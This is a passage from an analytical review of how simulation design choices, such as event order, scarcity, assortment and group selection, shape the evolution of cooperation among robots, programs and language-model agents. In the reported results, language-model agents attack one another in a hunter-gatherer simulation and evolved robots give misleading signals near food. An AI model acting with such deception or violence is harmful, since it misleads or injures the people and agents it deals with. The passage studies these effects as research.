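Jha and colleagues looked for the missing part of the explanation in a much simpler model. It has 1,000 agents that always cooperate or always defect, meet at random and keep their energy from one meeting to the next. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One agent in each pair also copies its strategy over the other's, with a probability equal to its share of the pair's energy. Changing only the order of events reverses the outcome:

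| Order of events | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, compare energy, copy | Defection |
| Compare energy, interact, copy | Cooperation |
| Compare energy, copy, interact | Cooperation |

If a cooperator and a defector each have 10 units and interact before their resources are compared, the cooperator ends up with 8 units and the defector with 13.5, and the defector has a 63 per cent chance of copying itself. If the comparison comes first, each has a 50 per cent chance.

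The order also determines which strategy ends up with the energy gained through exploitation, because copying replaces an agent's strategy but not its energy. If the comparison comes first and the cooperator wins, both agents are cooperators after the interaction and the copying, and one of them holds the 3.5 units it gained as a defector. With this order, exploitation adds energy to cooperators as often as to defectors. The strategies then differ only in that pairs of cooperators gain energy while pairs of defectors lose it.

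Jha and colleagues present their main result as cooperation without assortment because partners meet at random. But if copying comes before the interaction, the two agents always have the same strategy when they interact, so assortment is complete. The simple model therefore looks more like an unusual way of satisfying Hamilton's rule than an exception to it.

Something similar may happen in the machine code. A new copy inherits the energy left in its half of the loop, so a program that steals from its partner and then overwrites it gains 12.8 units but leaves its own offspring with 16 fewer. Stealing can still help if the extra speed lets the program finish copying first, but the benefit is much smaller than the payoff table indicates.

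The machine-code programs can also evolve the order in which they steal and copy. When Jha and colleagues let agents in the simple model inherit one of the three orders along with a strategy, cooperation took over if mutual defection lost energy or broke even. Cooperators kept a substantial share even when two defectors each gained a unit. Most populations of language-model agents can't evolve this order, because the experiment's code scores them before copying them, the order that favoured defectors.

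In one recorded meeting between machine-code programs, a program that didn't steal started with 200 units and its partner with 157. The partner took 16 units, and the first program immediately overwrote the instruction that had taken them. The first program later forced the partner to halt and replaced it with a copy of itself. The first program still counts as the cooperator, although the partner surely lost more by being erased than the first program did by losing 16 units.

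Stealing did spread in one variant, in which the program with more energy always ran first and a new instruction let programs share energy. With a theft size of 16, a large part of the population stole. When the simulator deducted each instruction's energy from the program whose memory it used, rather than from the program that executed it, sharing spread instead. So whether stealing is suppressed depends on details of the energy accounting that few designers would expect to affect social behavior.

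### Changing the amount and the spread

Jha and colleagues tried energy incomes from 12 to 64 units before settling on 24. Programs with too little income starved before they could copy themselves, while those with too much got all the energy they needed from the environment, so their partners' energy stopped mattering. The main results therefore apply to a middle level of supply, which the researchers chose because it produced interesting behavior.

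Jha and colleagues then made income depend on a program's location. Populations with random pairing ended up with simple replicators and little energy. Populations in which programs met only their immediate neighbours had far more energy and more complex code. Efficient replicators appeared first in the rich areas and later spread to poorer ones. Local pairing probably helped because a copy takes over its partner's location. With random pairing, that location may be too poor to run the copy's code, whereas a neighbour's location has similar income. Jha and colleagues describe the randomly paired populations as collapsing, but they measured that collapse in energy and complexity, so it is not direct evidence that stealing returned.

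In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and otherwise had to earn it by doing sums. The solo task was to add a constant to the program's own number, while the joint task was to add its partner's number instead, which took more instructions to read. Two programs that both did the solo task got 120 units each, and two that both did the joint task got 144 each. If they did different tasks, the solo solver got 168 and the joint solver got 48, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

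With the threshold at a quarter of capacity, programs came to favour the joint task, and a temporary rise in stealing faded. Local pairing increased the share of joint tasks that programs solved. The 255-unit limit may have weakened the temptation, because a program that already has 120 units fills up on either 144 or 168. The programs had a ready-made way to read each other's numbers. When they instead had to evolve a way to pass the numbers on, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions increased.

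The less free energy there was, the more sums the programs solved, but this was true of the solo task as well as the joint one. Scarcity made the programs work for their energy, while the rewards and the pairing affected whether they worked together.

### When sharing can keep others alive

The amount of food also limits how much sharing can help a hungry population. *Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure* (Pereda, Zurro et al., 2017) explores this in a model of 300 hunter-gatherers. In each period, each agent has a fixed chance of finding one unit of food and needs some fraction of a unit to avoid starving. An agent that finds food gives a share of it to one that didn't. The giver's strategy determines how much it shares and whether it prefers recipients who are generous themselves. After ten periods, agents imitate those that starved less often.

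Generosity evolved under moderate pressure. Agents kept what they needed, gave away the rest and favoured generous recipients. Under severe pressure, selection favoured giving little, but the population never settled on one strategy because none kept agents reliably fed. When food was plentiful, almost every strategy did well, so generosity drifted.

Severe pressure is different because sharing can no longer feed everyone. Suppose half of 300 agents find one unit of food each, and every agent needs 0.4 units. The 150 agents with food can spare 0.6 units each, which is enough to feed all the others. If only a fifth find food and every agent needs 0.8 units, the 60 agents with food can spare 0.2 units each, or 12 units in total. That feeds at most 15 of the 240 agents who found nothing.

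Language-model agents gave a less clear result in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Each simulation starts with eight hunter-gatherers, all run by GPT-5-mini, who can gather plants, hunt, share, rob, fight and have children. Prompts assign two agents to each of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who share their concern for others, kin-focused agents help their family, and selfish agents help nobody. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80:

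| Moral type | Abundant food (8 runs) | Scarce food (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 4 | 2 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 3 |
| Kin-focused | 6 | 0 |
| Selfish | 2 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the reciprocal agents' success under scarcity to their sharing with one another and excluding free riders. They also observed a few killings. Selfish agents attacked each other as competitors, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively.

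These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If scarcity made no difference, at least three of the five reciprocal survivals would fall in the four scarce runs by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The disappearance of the kin-focused type from the scarce runs is harder to attribute to chance, since all six of its survivals would fall in the abundant runs by chance only 3 per cent of the time. Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs in both conditions, so there is no sign that scarcity hurt them in particular. Zhou and colleagues repeated the abundant condition, but not the scarce one, with two other language models.

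Scarcity can also change a population for reasons unrelated to how its members treat each other. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes language-model agents that must find work to stay active. Cutting the available jobs from 12 to 6 shortened the active lives of the larger models, while three small models lasted through every round. If the models differ in how readily they cooperate, cooperation could rise or fall simply because some models need more resources to stay active.

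### When the supply varies over time

To isolate the effect of variation in supply, a designer has to hold the average constant. *Extreme Environments Perpetuate Cooperation* does this in a simulation of Neolithic farming households. A household needs 0.5 units of food per round, and the land yields 0.5 on average, but the yield rises and falls in waves. The number of waves in 10,000 rounds ranges from 1 to 128, so shortages can be long and rare or short and frequent. The evolving trait is the probability that a household will give some of its surplus to another that asks.

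In populations that started half generous and half selfish, giving did better with eight waves or fewer, and refusing did better with 16 or more. The paper's explanation is that sharing provides insurance against long shortages. But the effect was modest. In every surviving population, the probability of giving ended between 0.4 and 0.6, even if all the agents had started out completely generous or completely selfish. Random mutation alone tends to pull a probability towards the middle of its range, so selection on generosity may have been weak. When yields stayed low permanently, every population died out within 2,000 rounds.

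Resources can become more variable through bigger swings or more frequent ones. *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* reports a simulation, based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which bigger swings led to more cooperation. Among the farmers, however, more frequent swings favoured selfishness.

Resources can also move from place to place. Inaba and Akiyama (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability*, put agents on a grid with one or two rich spots, which represent places such as lakes. The main runs used 1,000 agents and two spots. Agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, which gives each agent a fitness between 0 and 1. Each square has a minimum fitness, which is lowest near the rich spots. An agent below the minimum copies its most successful neighbour and may move, while an agent above it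 stays as it is. A defector with no cooperating neighbours has a fitness of 0.018, so it can stay unchanged only in the richest areas, whereas a cooperator surrounded by eight other cooperators has a fitness of 0.982 and can stay unchanged almost anywhere.

When the resource-rich spots stayed still, defectors settled around them and cooperation did not become established. When each spot had a 10 per cent chance of shifting by one square at each step, defectors repeatedly ended up on poorer land, where they had to move or change strategy. Their large groups broke up, and small groups of cooperators replaced them. Faster shifts did not increase cooperation any further.

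Shifting resources increased cooperation only when agents were mobile enough to keep up with them. With low mobility and fewer than about 2,000 agents, shifting resources reduced cooperation because cooperators couldn't form groups. The benefit was also less noticeable when there was only one rich spot or when the population started with many cooperators.

In this model, a rich area is one where an agent can do badly without having to change. Agents don't eat anything, so moving the rich areas mostly exposes sheltered defectors to selection. Moving food might not have the same effect in a model where it adds directly to fitness.

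### When behaviour changes the resource

In all these models the supply comes from outside. When agents can deplete or restore it, the resource and the population's behaviour evolve together. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, describe the resource with this equation:

d*n*/d*t* = ε*n*(1 − *n*)[(1 + θ)*x* − 1]

Here *n* is the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant), and *x* is the share of cooperators. θ is the ratio of the rate at which cooperators restore the resource to the rate at which defectors deplete it, and ε sets how quickly the resource responds. The resource recovers when *x* exceeds 1/(1 + θ). If θ is 2, for example, more than a third of the population must cooperate for the resource to recover.

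The outcome depends on which behaviour does better when the resource is low. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) considers the case in which defection does better when the resource is abundant and cooperation does better when it is depleted. Defectors spread when the resource is abundant and run it down. Cooperators then return and restore it, and the cycle repeats.

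Cao and colleagues assume instead that the game is a prisoner's dilemma whether the resource is abundant or depleted. Without intervention, both cooperation and the resource disappear. They add a fine for defection and compare two timings for it. If the fine applies when resources are abundant, full cooperation becomes stable once the fine exceeds what a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator in those conditions. A population that starts with too few cooperators or too little of the resource can still collapse.

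If a fine applies only when the resource is scarce, it fades as cooperators restore the resource, and defection becomes profitable again. The population may then go through cycles, or settle into a mixture of cooperators and defectors with the resource in a poor state. This result assumes an infinitely large, well-mixed population and fines that cost nothing to impose, so it supports early enforcement only where those assumptions are roughly right.

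How fast the resource changes can determine whether such cycles last. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that this speed is critical when the resource has its own dynamics. It also finds that speed doesn't determine whether cycles persist in an earlier model by Weitz and colleagues, in which the agents' behaviour drives the resource to one extreme or the other. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where the resource varies from place to place, fast enough updating turns the oscillations into an equilibrium. An experiment that stops partway through a slow cycle could show high or low cooperation, depending on when it stops.

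*Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026) discusses a simulation of the ancient kingdom of Aksum in which agents inherit either cooperation or defection. Agents can improve the soil by working together, but the improvement fades unless they keep it up. The population repeatedly grows and crashes. These crashes alone are not evidence that defectors ruined the land, because such cycles are typical of models in which agents eat local food, multiply and outgrow the supply.

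### Why scarcity can push either way

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is an influential demonstration that scarcity leads to conflict, but its agents learn rather than evolve. In its Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Hitting the rival twice removes it from the game for a while but earns no reward. Each agent adjusted its own neural network by trial and error over 40 million steps, and neither copied the other.

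The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents gained nothing by firing. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a companion game where two wolves earned more by hunting together, agents with larger networks cooperated more. The effect of scarcity may therefore depend on whether the agents can learn the behaviour it rewards.

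The donation game helps to reconcile Gathering with the hunter-gatherer model. Food is worth more to a hungry agent, so scarcity raises the benefit of help, *b*, when the recipient is hungry, and its cost, *c*, when the donor is hungry. In Pereda and colleagues' model, each agent's luck is independent of the others'. Under moderate scarcity, an agent with food to spare can therefore often save one that has none, and *b* is much larger than *c*. Under severe scarcity, even lucky agents have almost nothing to spare, so the gap closes.

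In Gathering, any apple one agent takes is lost to the other, and neither depends on the other for food, so scarcity makes removing the rival more valuable. Floreano and colleagues' robots faced a similar problem at their crowded food source, where a newcomer took up space and brought no benefit. The machine-code programs also competed, but energy left with a partner could end up powering a copy of the program that left it.

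Abundance has different effects for the same reason. In Gathering it removed the motive for attack, but among the hunter-gatherers it removed the advantage of sharing, so generosity drifted. Even when scarcity makes help very valuable, cooperators lose ground if their help reaches defectors as often as it reaches other cooperators. The hunter-gatherers avoided this by favouring generous recipients. In the simple model of copying, cooperation won when each pair's gains and losses went to a single strategy.

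## Choosing who is copied and who meets whom

The hunter-gatherers in Pereda and colleagues' model avoided helping free riders by choosing generous recipients. Many simulated agents can't judge their partners, but a designer can get a similar result by controlling who meets whom. The designer can also choose parents by comparing whole groups instead of individuals. Both settings can make cooperation advantageous, and theory gives fairly exact conditions for when they do.

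### How much assortment cooperation needs

Assortment is the tendency of agents to meet others that behave as they do. By Hamilton's rule, cooperators in the donation game earn more than defectors whenever *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the fraction of the time that agents meet their own type instead of a random partner. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the rule in 1964.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold for *r* is one third. If 10 per cent of the population cooperates and *r* is 0.5, cooperators earn 0.65 and defectors 0.15. If *r* is 0.2, cooperators earn −0.16 and defectors 0.24. The threshold doesn't depend on how many agents cooperate, so enough assortment helps cooperators whether they are rare or common.

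When behaviour is inherited genetically, *r* is relatedness, or how much more alike two interacting agents are than two drawn at random. The simple form of the rule assumes that selection is weak and that effects on fitness add together, so that a second helper adds as much benefit as the first. Evolved robots can easily violate these assumptions, because one mutation may change how a robot steers, what it senses and how much it shares.

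Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested whether Hamilton's rule still held in that setting. They simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep it and earn *c* points, or share it and earn nothing while the other seven robots split *b* points.

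Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by mixing clones. For example, a group might contain three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. The chance that two randomly chosen robots in that group share a genome is 14 in 56, or 0.25. They crossed five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*, and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

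Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the populations drifted apart. The rule held even though selection was often strong. In two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, more than 40 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. However, they built the additivity assumption into the scoring, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which two helpers achieve more than twice as much as one.

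*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a related experiment in which the arena held small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed several. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, which gave them the highest individual scores. Related robots worked together to push the large ones, although this somewhat lowered their own scores.

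### Neighbours on a network

Assortment can also arise without clones. If agents interact only with their neighbours, and new copies appear close to their parents, cooperators end up next to other cooperators. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when this is enough. Each agent in their model occupies a point on a network and has *k* neighbours. A cooperator pays *c* for every neighbour and gives each of them *b*. The condition depends on how the program replaces agents:

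| Replacement rule | What happens at each step | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place according to fitness | *b*/*c* > *k* |
| Imitation | A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, according to fitness | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 |
| Birth–death | An agent reproduces according to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never met |

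With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, death–birth replacement favours cooperation on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four. Imitation doesn't favour it even on the ring, because *b*/*c* would have to exceed 4.

The death–birth condition comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty place. Under weak selection, the cooperator's *k* − 1 other neighbours include on average one more cooperator than the defector's do, because copies settle near their parents. The cooperator therefore receives an extra *b* but loses *ck* by helping its *k* neighbours, so it does better if *b* > *ck*.

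Under birth–death replacement, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator gives something up to provide it. A designer who writes "reproduce, then replace a neighbour" instead of "remove an agent, then fill the gap" can eliminate the advantage of living among cooperators without changing the game or the network.

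A similar problem affects any population in which relatives stay close together. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) cites theoretical work in which increased local competition cancels out the benefit of meeting relatives. An agent that helps its neighbour may be helping a relative, but if neighbours compete for the same places, the gain comes partly at the expense of other relatives nearby.

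In these results, "favours" means only that a single cooperator takes over a population of *N* defectors with a probability above the 1/*N* expected from drift alone, and that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators less often than that. In a population of 100, a favoured cooperator could still die out 98 times in 100. The derivation assumes weak selection, a fixed network and a population much larger than *k*. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500, running each setting a million times, they found that a ratio above *k* was necessary but not always sufficient. The fit was better in the larger population, and worse on networks where some agents had far more neighbours than others.

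Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replace *k* with an "effective degree", the number of neighbours adjusted for some links being stronger than others. An agent with many acquaintances but only a few close partners may have a low effective degree. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold on a large network is roughly the average number of neighbours if all agents update their strategies equally often. It falls if well-connected agents update less often than poorly connected ones, and rises if they update more often.

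Where a simulation places offspring affects cooperation even when agents can move. Gibbons, Griffith and O'Riordan, in *The Impact of Environmental and Evolutionary Factors on the Emergence of Cooperation*, put 100 agents on a grid and let them evolve rules for following, fleeing from or ignoring the cooperators and defectors next to them. When offspring appeared at random places, cooperation depended on good movement rules, and took over in 93 per cent of runs under the best settings. When offspring appeared next to their parents, cooperators formed clusters with little help from movement. The machine-code programs in the energy experiment also benefited from meeting only their neighbours, though probably in part because neighbouring locations had similar incomes.

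### Competition between groups

Instead of controlling who meets whom, a designer can let groups compete. Nowak's *Five Rules* gives a condition for a simple version. Agents help only members of their own group, reproduce according to their payoffs and leave their offspring in the group. A group that reaches its maximum size, *n*, sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears, which keeps the number of groups at *m*. Defectors do better than cooperators within each group, but groups with more cooperators grow and split faster. Selection favours cooperation if:

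*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Many small groups are therefore better for cooperation than a few large ones. With 128 groups of four, the ratio has to exceed only 1.03, whereas with eight groups of 64 it has to exceed 9. The donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 has a ratio of 3, which is high enough only in the first case. The formula assumes that selection is weak, that groups rarely split and that nobody moves between them.

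Researchers have argued over whether this process differs from Hamilton's. Traulsen and Nowak presented a model of this kind as group selection and questioned whether it could be understood through relatedness. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) replied with *Group Selection and Kin Selection: Two Concepts but One Process*. There is a good case for treating the two as one process here, because offspring stay in their parents' group, which makes groupmates more alike than strangers. Randomly formed groups of unrelated agents lack this resemblance, so competition between them has to work in another way.

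Selecting whole groups can favor cooperation by removing the personal disadvantage of helping. Suppose a program copies every member of a winning group equally often, whatever each member scored. In a group of ten, an agent that gives up one point to provide three for the group raises the group's average by 0.2. Because the agent's chance of being copied depends only on that average, helping is in its own interest, even if no groupmate is a relative.

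Cooperation can last even if groups don't eliminate their cheaters. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* models selection on both individuals and groups, and finds that the emergence of cheaters can help cooperators survive in the long term and is sometimes essential to their survival.

### Robots that signalled for their colony

The robot experiment by Floreano and colleagues tested relatedness and group competition separately and together. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. The food and the poison gave off the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere in an arena three metres square. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey at the food and black at the poison. A robot that shone its blue light in the right place could therefore save the others a wasted trip.

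Colonies consisted either of ten clones (*r* = 1) or of ten unrelated robots (*r* = 0). Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots in the whole population became the pool of parents. Under colony selection, the pool was all 200 robots in the 20 best colonies, including any robots that had scored badly. Each of the four combinations ran for 500 generations in 20 replicate populations. The researchers then repeated everything with the blue lights disabled to measure what the lights contributed.

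| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Score with lights disabled | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Highest | Improved scores |
| Clones | Best individuals | Middle | Improved scores |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Lowest | Improved scores |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Middle | Reduced scores |

Either clones or colony selection was enough to make the lights useful. Among clones, a robot that gives up its place at the food still benefits its own genome, whichever copy the program selects. Under colony selection, a robot's own score counts only as a tenth of the colony's. The lights made colonies worse off only when neither clones nor colony selection was used. In her thesis, Mitri puts that loss at 4.7 per cent, compared with gains of 7 to 17 per cent in the other three treatments.

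With clones and colony selection, the robots evolved two signalling systems. In 12 of the 20 replicates they lit up near the food, and other robots approached the light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those, robots avoided the light. Signalling food led to a higher average score than signalling poison (259.6 compared with 197.0). A robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when a crowd of robots blocks the red light of the food.

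Nevertheless, no population that had established the poison signal switched to the food signal over the last 200 generations. If a robot started lighting up at the food, the others would drive away, and if it started approaching blue light, it would drive to the poison. Switching helps only if senders and receivers change together, so populations kept whichever system became established first. Colony selection among clones ensured that the signals were helpful, but not that they were the best possible.

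Robots in the other two cooperative treatments could change signals more easily, because their poison signals were weaker and they had less to lose by switching. Clones under colony selection lit up 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected poison, compared with only 18.3 per cent for clones under individual selection and 24.0 per cent for unrelated robots under colony selection. Three replicates of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection later switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

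When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, their lights became misleading. In all 20 replicates, the robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 they were still attracted to blue light. These colonies scored lower than similar colonies without working lights, so being able to communicate harmed them. Mitri's follow-up work reinterprets the behaviour as concealment near the food, but this does not change the effect on colony scores.

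With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection did worst, because a colony's average is a poor measure of any one of its ten different genomes. The program copies poor foragers that happen to be in good colonies and discards good foragers that happen to be in bad ones. Clones avoid this problem because all ten robots have the same genome. The final scores of the four treatments therefore depend on both how well selection improves foraging and whether the signals help. Comparing them with the scores from disabled lights separates the two effects.

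*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is rarely practical to reward each robot for exactly what it added to its group. The calculation has to consider every possible subset of the group, and there are 1,024 subsets of ten robots but more than a billion of 30. A common shortcut is to use a swarm of clones, so that the designer has only one controller to optimise. A central program has to do the copying, so this shortcut isn't available to robots that learn from one another after deployment. Cazenille and colleagues warn that if such robots score themselves by a measure that differs even slightly from the group's goal, the whole swarm can settle on behaviour that is worse for the group.

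### Evolving motives separately from skills

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) later applied the same two ideas to agents that learn during their lives, using two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many destroys the supply.

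Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned by trial and error over many games. An agent could also have a small reward network, which turned the recent or expected rewards of all five players into an extra reward for that agent. Evolution adjusted this network more slowly than learning adjusted the policy. For example, the extra reward might evolve to be lower when the agent earned more than the others.

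In one version of the experiment, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put similar agents in the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how long an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, it depended on how far an agent's return fell below the group's average. The Harvest measure is cruder because an agent that is bad at finding apples also looks cooperative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't normally provide honest signals of cooperativeness.

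Their alternative was to evolve the policy and reward networks in separate populations. The five players in a game shared a reward network but had different policies, so in the terms of the robot experiment they were clones in their rewards but mostly unrelated in their policies. The program judged each policy by its own player's return and the reward network by the total return of all five. Group selection therefore applied only to the reward network, and a skilful policy didn't lose credit because its teammates played badly.

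Wang and colleagues report that this method resolved the dilemmas without the hand-written social preferences that earlier work had used. The result is some years old and concerns small networks on a grid. The method also combines evolution with learning, so the result isn't evidence that selection alone would produce the same behaviour. The paper's main contribution is the idea that a designer can choose a different level of selection for each part of an agent.

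### What group size does to language-model strategies

Willis and colleagues (2026) removed almost every form of assortment. Their agents represent people who use AI assistants and copy the model and attitude (Collective or Selfish) of users who seem to be doing better. The program forms groups of 4 or 64 at random, and agents see how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones.

The agents played the public goods game with its doubled pot and two other dilemmas. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes one unit each, and extra contributions are wasted. In the shared-resource game, agents harvest either gently or intensively. The stock recovers fully if everyone harvests gently, but a full stock is gone after one round if everyone harvests intensively.

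These were the final results, with welfare again running from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best):

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Large groups ended up Selfish and poor in all three games. In the collective risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes would score about 24, so the 23 there is not a partial success. Contributing nothing still beats the worst case, in which contributions fall just short of the target and are wasted. Selfish strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini made up 80 per cent of the final population in the collective risk game and 65 per cent in the public goods game.

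Small groups partly restored cooperation in the public goods and shared-resource games, more clearly in welfare than in attitudes. In the public goods game, the Collective share was still below the 50 per cent expected from mutation alone, so selection still worked against Collective agents, though less strongly than in large groups. Much of the welfare came from Selfish strategies that cooperated anyway, especially those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

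Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection is responsible. When groups are small, some will consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and if those groups do very well, other users will copy their members. The paper's robustness check gives a reason to doubt this. If lucky groups were sustaining cooperation, giving each agent more games per generation should weaken the effect, because good and bad luck would average out. But raising the number of games from 4 to 16 barely changed the Collective shares in groups of four, which were 40, 19 and 54 per cent.

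The payoffs may provide a simpler explanation. An agent that contributes one unit to the public good gets back 2/*n*. In a group of four, it gets back 0.5, so it loses 0.5 and the others gain 1.5 between them. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03, so it loses 0.97 and the others gain 1.97. The ratio of the others' gain to the agent's loss falls from 3 to about 2. An agent also has less influence in a large group. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round, and one defector can change the share of cooperators much more among four players than among 64.

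Group size can also cause problems unrelated to selection. Before running evolution, the researchers tested groups with fixed mixtures of strategies. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies reached only half the possible welfare, while Collective strategies from the other two models did well at every size. A designer who increases group size may therefore change the incentives, the agents' influence on one another and the competence of their strategies all at once. To separate the effect of the incentives, the designer could raise the multiplier along with group size so that each contribution always returned half a unit to the contributor.

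### What happens to outsiders

Clones and group scoring promote cooperation within a group, but they may also encourage agents to harm outsiders. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favor harming agents whose relatedness is negative. Relatedness measures similarity compared with the population average, so if groupmates are more similar than average, outsiders must be less similar than average and have negative relatedness.

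Suppose a population consists of *m* equally large groups of clones that all compete for places in the next generation. A randomly chosen agent has an average relatedness of zero to the population as a whole, and a relatedness of 1 to its own group, which is a share 1/*m* of that population. Its relatedness to outsiders must then be −1/(*m* − 1). An act that costs the agent *c* and takes *d* from an outsider therefore spreads if:

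*d*/(*m* − 1) > *c*

With two groups, a group benefits from giving up one point whenever that makes its rival lose more than one. With 100 groups, as in the robot experiment, the rival has to lose more than 99 points for each point given up, because hurting one colony barely holds back the other 98. The danger from clones and group scoring should therefore be greatest in contests between a few large teams.

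A related weakness of group scoring is that it rewards gains made at outsiders' expense. If a designer scores simulated sellers by their joint profit and leaves buyers out of the score, price fixing counts as cooperation, and it can arise without the sellers being hostile to anyone.

The experimental evidence that agents turn against outsiders is limited. In the model with coloured tags, cooperators help only agents of their own colour, but the designer wrote that rule into their strategies. In Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer simulation, kin-focused agents pre-emptively attacked selfish ones, but they had been prompted to favour their families. Together, these results show that group loyalty supplied by a designer can survive selection or lead to violence, but they do not show that clones or group scoring create it.

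Some of the robot results suggest the opposite. Waibel and colleagues used physically identical robots that couldn't remember past encounters, so a robot couldn't favour its relatives within a group. Highly related robots evolved to share with whoever was in their group. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help, while those with random partners helped less often than chance. The helpful robots never met a stranger while evolving, so they couldn't evolve a different response to one. In mixed pairs, they would probably help strangers too and be outcompeted by those that didn't help.

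This suggests that, besides cloning or group scoring, hostility requires agents to meet outsiders while they are evolving and to be able either to recognise them or to harm them without harming their own group. Floreano and colleagues let each colony forage alone, so their robots could not attack or mislead another colony. Their experiment is therefore not evidence that colony selection makes agents kind to outsiders.

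A designer can reduce the risk by sorting agents by behaviour instead of ancestry. The ranking that Wang and colleagues used in Cleanup would group cleaners together whatever their lineage, so newcomers could join the cooperative games by cooperating. Agents might still evolve to rank as cooperative without helping much.

The robot experiment could also test the theory directly. Two colonies could share an arena, each with its own colour of light so that the robots could tell them apart. Researchers could vary how many colonies competed for places in the next generation. If the negative relatedness of outsiders matters, robots should evolve to lure the other colony away from food more often when two colonies compete than when 100 do.

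## Adding repeated meetings, reputation and punishment

Cloning, local pairing and group scoring can sustain cooperation even among agents that remember nothing, like the robots that Waibel and colleagues simulated. If agents can remember or find out what others have done, defecting now can hurt them later. The partner may refuse to help next time, other agents may hear about the defection and refuse too, or an agent may give up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. A designer controls the strength of these effects by setting the chance that two agents meet again, how much they can learn about each other's past, and how much payoff an agent gives up to punish.

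### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that after each round of the donation game, the same two agents play again with probability *w*. They then play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn *b* − *c* each per round. An agent that always defects gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Once tit-for-tat is common, it therefore resists defectors if:

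(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

This simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. Biologists call the mechanism direct reciprocity. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *w* must exceed one third, so pairs must play more than 1.5 rounds on average.

Hamilton's rule has the same form, with relatedness in place of *w*, but there is an important difference. Enough relatedness helps cooperators even when they are rare, whereas a tit-for-tat player among defectors gives away *c* in every first round and gets nothing back. It does better than defectors only if tit-for-tat players make up more than this share of the population:

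*c*(1 − *w*) / [*w*(*b* − *c*)]

The share is a half when *w* = 0.5 and under 6 per cent when *w* = 0.9. Repeated meetings therefore create a tipping point, and a population's starting mix can determine which side it ends up on.
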